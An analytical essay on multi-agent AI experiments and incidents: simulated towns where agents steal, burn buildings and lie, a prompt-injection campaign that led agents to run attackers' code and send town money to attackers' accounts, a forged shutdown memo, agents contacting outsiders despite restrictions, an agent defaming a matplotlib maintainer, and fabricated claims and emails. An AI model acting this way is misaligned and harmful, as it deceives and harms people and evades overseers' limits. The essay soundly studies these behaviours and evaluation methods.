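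Both versions were pursuing a goal that the company had written, but they chose very different means. The same is true of the two versions of Anchor. In the Grok town, Anchor told another agent to "punch the complacency out" as it hit back. That theme came from its role description, which calls complacency the enemy. The Claude version of Anchor used its first day to propose a rule that public research claims must be testable.

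The Claude agents made 58 proposals and cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour, even though the prompt told them not to vote for everything. Emergence AI calls this a rubber stamp. The voting rules may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it, so the last three agents often had no reason to vote, and proposals received just under six votes on average. But agents could have voted against a proposal before it passed, and they rarely did.

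### Mira's vote to remove itself

The best-known episode took place in the mixed town, where Flora and the behaviour analyst Mira both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. According to Huxiu, the two formed an alliance, gained power and burned down public institutions before their relationship broke down. The town then voted on whether to remove Mira, and Mira cast the deciding vote in favour. It wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

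According to Verdict, the company called this the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". Mira's vote is surprising because every agent had been told in its prompt that its ultimate goal was to live, explore and thrive.

But a deciding vote under a 70% rule means most of the other agents involved had already voted the same way. The prompt also asked the model to play a character with moods, relationships, a diary and a "soul", and disgraced leaders who accept banishment are common in fiction. The removal ended this character and its memories but did not affect the model. The diary shows how the model explained the vote in character, and that explanation may not be what caused the vote.

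Emergence AI also reports that Mira began testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate the human operators. The company describes this as awareness that it hadn't explicitly programmed. But Mira's role description included instructions to run social experiments, set up trust tests and spread "strategic information", so experimenting on people as well as agents went only slightly beyond its role.

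### Did Claude's agents learn to break rules?

Claude's agents reportedly turned to intimidation and theft once they lived among other models in the mixed town. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The whole pattern consists of three acts by one agent: Kade, the risk researcher, who was one of two Claude agents in the mixed town. On day ten, after Flora had twice burned both Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke no rules. The three acts make up 0.04% of the two agents' 8,168 actions.

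The same character committed no violations in the Claude town, but it took only 1,826 actions there, compared with 4,122 in the mixed town. If it had committed violations at the mixed town's rate, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing none in the shorter record. The other nine Claude agents also had no violations, which makes a real difference more likely. However, nobody in the Claude town burned down anyone's home. Kade may have been retaliating against one agent rather than adopting a norm of theft, and a Claude agent might have done the same in any town where someone burned down a home.

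The Grok agents changed more. Their violation rate fell from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the calmer agents around them. That could be right, since the Grok town's first fights were chains of retaliation, and a punch is less likely to set off a chain if the victim walks away. But the Grok agents also had different roles in the two towns. They filled all ten in their own town, including the mediator, whose job was to cause conflict, but only three in the mixed town: the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist.

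To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare different models playing the same character. The paper does this for Kade, whose violation rate was 3.6% when played by Grok in its own town and 0.07% when played by Claude in the mixed town. The surroundings differed as well as the model, but the comparison is strong evidence that the role alone did not cause the violence.

The company also suggests that mixing models may limit escalation, because crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off at 352 crimes. By its own account, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. The town also lost one of its two main offenders when Mira was voted out; she and Flora had committed 91% of the violations that the paper counts. Crime could therefore have levelled off without the remaining agents becoming more restrained.

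### The second round

The second round began on 29 June 2026, and reports of the results had appeared by September. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes eight towns, each with the same ten profiles. Seven of the towns each ran on a single model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mix of models.

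Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, according to Inc. Russia. The experiment used more than 850,000 model calls. The company ran each town only once, and it warned that the results couldn't show how often any behaviour occurs.

After leaving the agents alone for the first few days, the researchers tested them with three planned attacks:

- **Days 4 to 7:** hostile messages offering free credits, in three waves. The first came from an unknown sender and the second appeared to come from a resident. Both linked to a page with code for the agents to run. The third put the hostile instructions in the message itself, so no click was needed.
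- **Day 10:** a forged memorandum from the town's administration, warning that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town.
- **Day 13:** a search tool that could read every agent's private diary and notes, openly described as the result of a hack.

The Grok town ended on its fourth day, so only seven towns faced the attacks. In all seven, agents recognised the hostile messages and warned others.

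### Recognising a threat and acting on it

The warnings did not prevent the damage. In the Gemini town, one agent identified the attack within minutes, but all ten agents encountered it, and one used the supplied code to increase its own balance. Three days later, that agent burned down the bank because it believed this would create new money, an idea the attackers' page had more or less suggested. The town's money went to accounts the attackers had named, and internal data went to an outside server.

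Three agents in the Mistral town saved the attackers' code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. None of the towns cleaned up what the attack left behind. About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent in the Gemini town found the link in an old message and tried to open it again to "discover the system's secrets", but the page was offline by then.

The researchers conclude that the agents' reasoning was disconnected from their actions. A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that one agent in a town recognised the attack and another, which may not have read or believed the warning, fell for it. Saying that the town recognised the threat hides the difference between the two agents.

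Other cases do show the gap within a single agent. The Gemini agent that identified the attack later copied the attackers' style to cheat its neighbours out of money. When the private notes became searchable, an agent in the Qwen town said it valued integrity too much to read them, then searched other agents' records six times for secrets and blackmail material. A second Qwen agent read another's diary, wrote that the real abuse would be deciding to use what it had found, and soon ran the same search again.

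Part of the reason may be that the model generates a public statement and a later action in separate calls, and the promise is only one part of the later prompt, if it appears there at all. In the first round, the prompt also included a section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", with a warning that passive observation uses up energy. It also mentioned "many secrets to uncover". If the company kept these lines for the second round, the agent that reopened the hostile link to discover secrets was doing roughly what its instructions encouraged.

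Agents in the GPT-5.5 town ran eleven searches with the hacked tool, all to find out what had leaked about the tool itself. Six minutes after the tool appeared, one agent publicly promised not to search other agents' diaries for blackmail material. Another offered two credits for proof that someone had based a vote or decision on leaked information. In the Gemini town, nine agents ran 185 searches, but one agent ran 140 of them. The difference between the two towns' totals therefore comes mostly from that agent.

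Emergence AI argues that software should block agents from running code from strangers or sending money to unknown accounts, rather than relying on the agents' judgement. Qubit points out that Emergence AI sells services based on this approach. The evidence still supports the recommendation, because one agent ran the code despite another's warning, and a software block would have prevented that.

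### The forged memorandum

No town's agents checked the memorandum before reacting to it, though they had daily news and could have looked for reports of such a law. The press accounts give times for three towns.

| Town | First public correction | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None reported | Passed a constitutional amendment after 78 minutes and five more later |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | After 2 hours 45 minutes | Continued to treat the shutdown as real despite the correction |
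| Claude Opus 4.8 | After two days | Had already built further ideas around the threat |

The Gemini agents imagined a parallel world they could copy themselves to, and agreed to move there together at 8 p.m. No such world existed, and they never tried to build it. They did pass a law on "holographic preservation" and vote unanimously to abolish the town's bank.

DeepSeek's agents were the quickest to find a correction, but it had little effect. Over the next five days, agents referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries. The agent that had published the correction made 56 of them. It may have forgotten the correction, or its prompt may have included dozens of messages about the threat around a single correction.

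The correction also did not rule out a future shutdown law. DeepSeek's agents established that none had been passed, but the memorandum said lawmakers were preparing one, so an agent could accept the correction and still be worried. Preparing for a shutdown was not absurd, since most of the towns did close about six days later, when the experiment finished. The failure was that agents changed their constitution because of a message nobody had tried to confirm.

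The GPT-5.5 town is a warning against judging agents by what they say they value. Its residents called a search that had demonstrably found nothing a "clean null", and used the phrase 863 times. They treated such a result as an achievement, yet they too reacted to the memorandum before looking anything up. The phrase may have become popular only later, so this isn't necessarily another case of agents ignoring their own standard.

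### The Claude town contacts people outside

The Claude town's most unusual behaviour was trying to contact people outside the simulation, which nobody had asked the agents to do. According to Inc. Russia, the agents were analysing their economy when they concluded that they needed outside contact. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people.

The agents kept this aim through several rounds of restrictions. When the researchers finally blocked contact, the agents decided there was no point in continuing their work and adopted a "vow of silence". Messages between them fell by about 81%, although they had instructions to carry on.

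This is stronger evidence of agents acting on their own initiative than Mira's experiments on the operators, because no reported role description calls for anything like it. However, the first round's prompt referred to secrets "in Emergence World and beyond" and to doing what is best for "the universe beyond it". Similar wording in the second round could have encouraged the agents to look outside.

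The agents' persistence is also hard to attribute to the model alone, because once several of them had saved the project to memory, each session could begin with it again. Rerunning the town with the project removed from the agents' notes would show whether they returned to it without a reminder. The ten agents who made the vow were copies of one model, so it shouldn't count as ten independent decisions.

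### How far can the towns rank the models?

In the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed most clearly from Gemini and Grok, whose towns were violent. Claude's agents committed no recorded crimes in their own town, while Gemini's and Grok's broke rules in about one action in twenty. In the mixed town, where agents shared the same surroundings, Gemini's violation rate was still roughly a hundred times Claude's. The difference in roles is unlikely to explain a gap that large, especially since the company reports similar outcomes in repeated runs.

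The company's crime totals count only successful uses of three tools, for punching, theft and arson, so an agent can lie, threaten or buy votes without adding to them. The rules explicitly prohibited deception, although Akkil and colleagues elsewhere describe it as breaking no explicit rule.

The Claude town had the most confirmed cases of deception. A language model searched 70,489 actions for possible deception, and the researchers checked its flags against the towns' records. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town, 12 in the mixed town, five in the Gemini town, four in the Grok town and none in the GPT-5-mini town. Typically, an agent begged for a credit and claimed to have none when it still had some. Another 11 flags in the Claude town came from declared experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims.

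These numbers don't show that Claude is the most dishonest model either, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five cases, and all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Grok town had four confirmed cases in about four days, which is close to the Claude town's daily rate. In the mixed town, none of the confirmed lies came from a Claude agent. But "zero crimes" doesn't mean that the Claude agents followed all the rules. Their first flagged lie appeared on the tenth date in the log, so a one-week trial would have found none.

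Even a check against the records can misjudge an agent. In the mixed town, the Town Hall marked a proposal to create a new resident, Lux, as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors wrote a welcome letter and prepared for Lux's arrival. The audit lists the invention of Lux as misinformation, but an agent that mentioned Lux after the vote may have trusted the town's official record.

The choice of models also affects the ranking. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast come from their makers' cheaper lines, and Grok ran in a version that doesn't reason before it acts. Claude Sonnet comes from Anthropic's middle line, above the smaller Haiku. Akkil and colleagues describe the four models as matched by cost and decline to rank them. A fairer test would include Haiku or compare Sonnet with larger models from the other companies.

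The second round shows that ranking companies by one model is misleading. GPT-5-mini's agents died within a week, while GPT-5.5's were still active on day 13 and were the most restrained when offered other agents' secrets. In November, Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) still summarised the first round as a contest between a "Claude town" and a "GPT town", and its list of results didn't include model versions.

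The same article describes a review of 576 agent simulations, in which models could guess the purpose of the study 65.2% of the time. Some group effects disappeared or reversed when researchers reran the simulations. An agent that finds an arson tool beside a rule against arson could easily suspect that it is being tested. One model might then behave especially well, while another might treat the town as a game and play a villain. Readers can't tell from the crime counts whether the models were reacting in these ways or behaving as they would if they thought the consequences were real.

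### What Grok's second early end adds

Grok's town died out on about day four in the first round and on day four in the second. The second town used a newer model, Grok 4.3, so the repetition is modest evidence that the first result wasn't a fluke of one version or one run. Only one of the seven single-model towns ended early in the second round, and chance alone would have made it Grok's one time in seven.

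The matching day is weaker evidence than it seems, because the platform sets how many credits agents start with and how fast their energy falls. Agents that fail to earn credits will run out on a similar schedule whatever their model. In the second round, the software deleted an agent only after it had spent 24 hours at zero energy, so the Grok agents must have been in serious trouble by the third day.

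The Grok towns failed to maintain their energy in both rounds. The cause could be poor planning, fighting that distracted the agents or took their credits, or a mismatch between Grok models and this scaffold, which requires every action to be a tool call and allows only one at a time. Reports of the second Grok town describe its loss of energy but don't mention a crime wave. In that round's mixed town, however, Grok's agents committed violent or illegal acts more often than the others, while in the first round's mixed town Gemini's agents committed them most often.

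The company could test these explanations by giving a Grok town free energy. If the agents lived for two weeks and kept fighting, the violence would be a lasting habit and a separate problem from starvation. If the fighting faded once they no longer needed credits, the shortage would be a likely cause of both the violence and the starvation.

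## Who is affected outside the experiment, and who answers for it?

The four people who replied to the Claude town's agents could have ignored them, but other outsiders had less choice. Agents have sent strangers false claims and unwanted thanks, and one published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code. Most of the known harm is minor, but the people affected had never agreed to take part. How easily they could find someone to answer for it depended largely on who had set up the agents.

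### Emails nobody asked for

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, AI Village's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote their benefits tool and puzzle game. According to Tekofsky, most of the emails contained invented claims, such as the supposed partnership with Heifer. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

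The agents also nearly misled the people they recruited for their own experiment that year, and the organisers had to step in. The agents were about to give a false impression of whether participants would be paid and whether an ethics board had approved the study. The error about ethics approval might have been worse, since people who believe a board has checked a study have less reason to ask questions themselves.

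On Christmas Day the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the Village's transcripts in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. To email Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, the agent found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change he had made on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then wrote and sent the email in about six minutes. It had already thanked two other programmers that morning.

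Pike responded publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. The email was polite and seems to have been accurate, so better fact-checking wouldn't have helped. Willison objected that the organisers let agents contact strangers without a person reviewing the messages first. The email also included a notice that conversations with the agent are published online by default, so even a private complaint could have been made public.

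Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, replied that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently. The organisers added an instruction against unsolicited emails to the agents' prompt, and he conceded that they should probably have done this during the poverty campaign. The organisers had published their own account of the 300 emails on 21 November, about five weeks before they added the instruction.

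Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor solution and that the organisers should disable the email accounts instead. He then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could register a new account elsewhere, so it would need the instruction anyway. Blocking unapproved websites would be stricter, but would also prevent much of what the Village was set up to study.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

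A more personal case followed in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python graphing library that people download about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers were receiving so much poor AI-written code that they began to require that a human understand each new contribution. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes how he applied this rule to an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun and closed its request to change the code.

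The agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh's character, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It made up some of what it said about him. Shambaugh explains that he had set the task aside for beginners and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to write the code. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, so they would have rejected it from a person too.

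Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then had to retract an article about the incident because it included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. A false post can damage someone's reputation whether or not it counts as bullying, a label that Gizmodo questioned in *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied a Developer*.

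The agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes his apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." He said he hadn't ordered the post or read it before it appeared. He usually sent the agent only a few words at a time, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reactions, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

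### Did the agent act on its own?

Shambaugh collected the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into this period. The post also showed typical signs of AI writing, and it appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written it by hand. This is strong evidence that software wrote and published the text, but the owner could still have asked for it in a private message that left no trace on GitHub.

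The claim that the owner did not order the attack rests on his word, which is weak evidence because someone who had ordered it would probably deny it too. His admission that he told the agent not to consult him is more believable, because it makes him look careless. His published statement contains the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that he left out a "not".

The owner also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and not to be intimidated by humans or AI. The file also included an instruction not to be "an asshole" and none to attack people, but a model playing this character could plausibly treat a rejected contribution as an insult.

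It is less clear who wrote the file. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like AI text. The owner said he didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared, but said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The forum might have influenced it, though most agents whose posts researchers tracked there changed little. The file also included an instruction to tell the user about any edits. If the agent rewrote its own personality, either it did not follow that instruction or the owner missed the message. A dated history of the file would resolve much of this uncertainty.

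Shambaugh carefully guesses that there is a 75% chance the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance a person was posing as an agent. The 75% covers both a file that the owner made combative and one that the agent changed itself, and he thinks the truth is somewhere between the two. He supports the 5% with an estimate that humans produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, which seems to be Li's unreliable figure.

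Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the public, because targeted harassment has become easy either way. It also makes little difference to the harm he suffered, but it matters more for deciding what to do next. An owner who orders an attack needs to be deterred, whereas a safer default setting might prevent an attack by an agent whose owner never looks at what it publishes.

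### How responsibility gets passed around

Groups of agents can also affect outsiders when there is no public experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and took part in an attack. Headlines often say such agents have gone rogue. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that this wording treats software like a person and obscures more important issues, such as who gave the agents their task and their access.

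Several parties had some part in the matplotlib case, and each could point to another:

- **The owner** chose the task and let the agent publish without review. He says he never asked for an attack, which shifts attention to the model and to lines in SOUL.md that he may not have written.
- **The model developer** trained the model that produced the text. But the owner switched between models from several companies so that none of them would see everything the agent did. Each company could say that another's model had written the post.
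- **The scaffold's author** supplied a default personality file that encourages agents to have opinions and to edit the file. OpenClaw's maintainers could answer that the published version was much more combative than theirs.
- **The platform**, GitHub, gave the agent a place to submit code and maintain its blog. It could say that account holders are responsible for what they publish.

The experimenter would normally be a fifth party, but here the owner filled that role as well.

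Another excuse, in a comment from the agent's account, was that an owner has little control over an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, because an owner can require approval for every post or switch the agent off. Because the comment also implied that the agent had deployed itself, it is poor evidence of what the owner did.

AI agents currently have no legal responsibility of their own. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, states that agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that this is not seriously disputed. An injured person therefore has to pursue a human or a company. It is less clear which one, and *Agents of Chaos* lists accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for later harm among the questions that legal scholars still need to address.

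Some people have suggested giving agents a limited form of legal personhood. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) argues against this because it would allow "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for something they set in motion. Companies are also legal persons, which helps people sue them, but they usually have assets to pay damages with. An agent would have only what its owner chose to give it.

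The agent's owner seems the best person to hold responsible first, because he decides what the agent can reach and can stop it. Malicious skills make responsibility harder to assign. The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that reviewers found 341 of them on OpenClaw's marketplace, and that they had compromised more than 9,000 installations. If one of those skills made an agent attack a stranger, the agent's owner would be partly a victim, and the skill's author would deserve most of the blame.

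Liability is also of little use to someone who can't find the owner. Shambaugh had a few clues about where the owner lived but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. Pike's case was much simpler, because the email named AI Village, and the same organisation had set the goal, built the scaffold and run the agent. Even so, the email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which had nothing to do with sending it.

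### The case for running them in public

Tekofsky argues that standard tests can't show what an agent does with a computer, internet access and an open-ended goal. The invented partnerships are a good example, since nobody had told the agents to make them up. After the Pike email, Binksmith gave a similar defence, that organisers can't learn how well agents run a shop or arrange an event unless the agents can deal with the outside world. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reported this defence with obvious scepticism.

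Open records also help outsiders work out what happened. Willison could trace the Pike email almost minute by minute because AI Village publishes its transcripts. MJ Rathbun's owner published a personality file but no full log of his messages, so nobody outside can confirm whether the owner ordered the attack. Both projects may be called experiments, but other people can learn much more from AI Village.

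The main objection is that the people affected didn't consent, and an apology afterwards doesn't change that. The public may benefit from an early warning, but a few strangers are harmed to provide it. To be useful, the warning must also lead to changes. AI Village discovered and published its agents' false emails, yet the agents could still write to strangers on Christmas Day. Open platforms also give attackers a real target, as the exposure of Moltbook's database showed.

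Organisers could gather much of the evidence without contacting strangers. If the Village's organisers had held every outgoing email for review, the drafts would have contained the same invented claims. They would have lost the recipients' reactions, including Heifer's refusal and how the agents interpreted it. Volunteers playing charity staff could provide some of these reactions, though they would probably be more patient than real staff with other work to do.

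Early warning also depends on someone collecting cases. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covers a claim that an agent removed someone from the gym's waiting list. In November, the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking online whether anybody was gathering examples of agents used for harassment. He expects both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common, but that is hard to check without a register of incidents.

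### Safeguards, and who would control them

Shambaugh has called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce this. He doesn't think the AI companies' own filters are enough, because people can run freely available models on their own computers. The table compares how five possible safeguards might have worked in the two best-documented cases.

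| Safeguard | AI Village's emails | The matplotlib attack |
|---|---|---|
| Verified owner | Little effect: the organisers were already known | Would have given Shambaugh someone to contact |
| Rate limit | Fewer emails | Little effect: one post did the damage |
| Human approval of outside contact | Could have stopped the false and unwanted emails | Could have stopped the post, if the owner had read it |
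| Full logs | Made the Pike email traceable | Could have shown whether the owner ordered the attack |
| A way to stop the agent | The organisers had one | The owner had one but waited |

Verification would need to identify a person, which Moltbook's check of an X account doesn't necessarily do. A platform could keep the person's name confidential and release it only through a legal process, which would protect owners from online mobs while giving injured people a way to reach them. But after Moltbook's failure to secure its database, owners would have good reason to hesitate to hand over their identity documents.

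At two minutes per email, checking all 300 of the Village's attempts before approving them would have taken ten hours over two weeks. That seems reasonable for an organisation that already watches its agents. An owner who doesn't want to be asked is a harder problem. MJ Rathbun's owner had told it to respond without him, so an approval setting that he could turn off would probably have made no difference.

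Restrictions also have a drawback for the experiment, because an agent that can't approach strangers has fewer ways to find donors or customers. One compromise would be to let agents write freely to people who have signed up to hear from them, and require approval for messages to anyone else.

Logs that include messages from people outside the experiment can compromise those people's privacy. Organisers could publish the agents' side in full and remove outsiders' names, addresses and replies unless those people agree to share them. Willison similarly hid the programmers' email addresses in his written account.

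A stop control is most useful if the owner isn't the only person who has it. Platforms can have one too. Moltbook's operators used theirs when they cancelled every login token, and GitHub could suspend a single account while it looked into a complaint. Freezing the account would be better than deleting it, since the record may be the only evidence an injured person has. For that reason, Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account.

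## What can these experiments show about an agent's judgement?

Even a full log of MJ Rathbun's messages wouldn't show whether the same model would have attacked Shambaugh if its SOUL.md had been gentler, or how often it would write a similar post with the same file. Answering these questions about judgement requires comparisons that most public experiments don't include.

### Making judgement testable

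An agent's judgement is how well it chooses what to believe and do, given what it knows, its task and the interests of others. Researchers can change each of these and see whether the agent's choices change too. An agent with good judgement should respond to new evidence, a different task or a greater risk to other people, but not to a different layout of the same instructions.

The outcome is often not enough to score a choice. In AI Village, according to Tekofsky, Gemini 3 Pro met its goal of emptying its inbox by archiving every email at once. That was efficient if the only aim was an empty inbox, but it was poor judgement if people were waiting for answers. Researchers have to establish what the task was for and what the agent knew about it before they can score such a choice.

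Researchers also have to separate what an agent says, what it does and why it does it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an OpenClaw agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent asked for help when it couldn't find its login details, but when Apple's form required a phone number, it invented one and told nobody. The log shows what the agent did, but the reason is less clear. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up the number.

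*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Getting one app published is enough to show that an agent can do it, but inventing one phone number doesn't show that an agent tends to invent things. Most claims about judgement are about propensity, so they need more evidence than claims about capability.

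A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, so no experiment can observe its judgement free of all instructions. "The model's own judgement" can only mean what stays the same across a range of reasonable prompts and scaffolds. Tracing a harmful act to the owner's instruction doesn't excuse the agent's judgement, because the agent may still have given too little weight to the interests of others.

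### Five rival explanations

**The owner's instructions.** Researchers can test this explanation by keeping the same model and changing its instructions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this with 23 models. The researchers wrote 11 scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected more than 600,000 responses. Instructions to pursue a goal, to act independently or to avoid misaligned behaviour had some of the largest effects. This makes it more plausible that the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" contributed to MJ Rathbun's attack, though only a rerun without that instruction could test this directly.

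People who retell a story about an agent also tend to leave out what humans contributed. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which became known for trying to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and lying to him to get past a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

**Role-play.** A model may do something striking because it suits the character or story in its prompt. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an actor, whose performance as a gangster tells us little about how he behaves at home. One test is to change the story but keep the structure of the choice. For example, some researchers tell a model both to finish a task and to let itself be shut down, then treat any failure to shut down as resistance. Summerfield and colleagues propose giving a model equally contradictory guidance about which dessert to recommend. If its responses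 are just as inconsistent, a wish to survive isn't needed to explain its behaviour in the shutdown experiment.

Emergence AI could test Mira's vote to remove itself in a similar way, by rerunning the town without the diary and the "soul" in the prompt. Role-play can still do harm, since an email written in character reaches a real inbox. But if the character caused the behaviour, it is more likely to recur with similar characters than in other uses of the same model.

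**The scaffold and accumulated memory.** Details that look trivial to a person can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers described the same self-interested character either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list. Two GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

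A comparison of models in a single scaffold can measure how each model reacts to the way that scaffold's prompt is written. Changing how the game's history was presented had little effect, but every version contained the same events, so the result provides little evidence about agents whose memories contain different events, such as those in AI Village.

Researchers could test the effect of memory by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes about broken interfaces to another model and starting a new copy of Gemini with no notes. If the other model also began to report its own misclicks as interface faults, the notes would be a likely cause. If the new copy of Gemini did so without the notes, the cause would more likely be the model itself.

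**Agents may believe they are being tested.** In AI Village, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning included the phrase "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". The Village was not a simulation, though the model may just have been using the word for its surroundings. Tekofsky reports that agents in late 2025 more often assumed they were in training or being evaluated, whereas earlier ones had occasionally mistaken themselves for humans. As in Emergence World, suspecting a test could make an agent behave better or worse, but Gemini's phrase doesn't show whether either happened.

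*SayDo* (2026) provides some evidence about how models act when they suspect a test. It tested models that control robots on hazardous tasks. Where their reasoning was visible, the models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of episodes where they responded once, and in 6% of those where they acted repeatedly and saw the results. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash seemed to suspect a test, 24% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion made the model more careful, because an obviously dangerous task could produce both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, but then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with it.

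A model that never mentions a test may still have detected signs of one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes detectors that use the internal activity of six openly available models to judge whether a prompt came from a test. The best detector for each model scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The signal was present even before the models were trained as assistants. But Summerfield and colleagues warn against treating the ability to recognise test material as knowledge of one's own situation. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, for example, without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

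Researchers can run the same task with and without signs that it is a test and compare the results. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, partly because hiding every sign is becoming impractical. They argue that an agent's awareness of a test matters little when measuring capability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it believes. They accept that this awareness is a bigger problem for tests of whether an agent behaves well.

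An agent may do something unlikely by chance, because a model's output is partly random. People also tend to decide that an event is remarkable after it has happened. If 100 different striking events could each happen in a run, independently and with a 1% chance, at least one will happen in about 63% of runs. Observers who haven't said in advance what they are looking for will therefore often find something to report.

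### What the 64 fabrications measure

AI Village's organisers reviewed 109,000 reasoning summaries and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Tekofsky's examples include fake web addresses and reports of actions the agents had never taken. The 64 cases amount to about one per 1,700 summaries, but this figure doesn't measure how often the agents deceived people.

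Many of the agents' actions are clicks or scrolls, so most of the summaries may have offered no opportunity to deceive anyone. Tekofsky gives no count of the factual claims agents made to others. If, for illustration, one summary in a hundred accompanied such a claim, there would be 1,090 claims, and the 64 cases would be about 6% of them.

The 64 cases also leave out false claims that agents made without stating an intention. Reading the full reasoning instead of summaries wouldn't fully solve this, because a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which a hint often changed a model's answer, but its reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

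Some of the 64 cases may have been placeholders like o3's rather than deception. Summerfield and colleagues define deception as misleading another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. An agent comes close to meeting this definition if it writes that it will invent a result and then reports the result as real, but not if it has forgotten that the result was invented.

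For a charity that receives an agent's email, the share of false claims matters more than how many of them were intentional. It is also easier to measure, because the organisers could check the claims in a random sample of emails against the logs without guessing what the agents intended.

### How many runs are enough?

If a behaviour occurs once, that shows it can happen but not how often it does. An event that doesn't happen is harder to interpret. If its chance in each run is *p*, the probability that it is absent from *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true chance were higher than this bound, the probability of never seeing the event in *n* runs would be less than 5%.

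| Independent runs without the event | 95% upper bound on its chance per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

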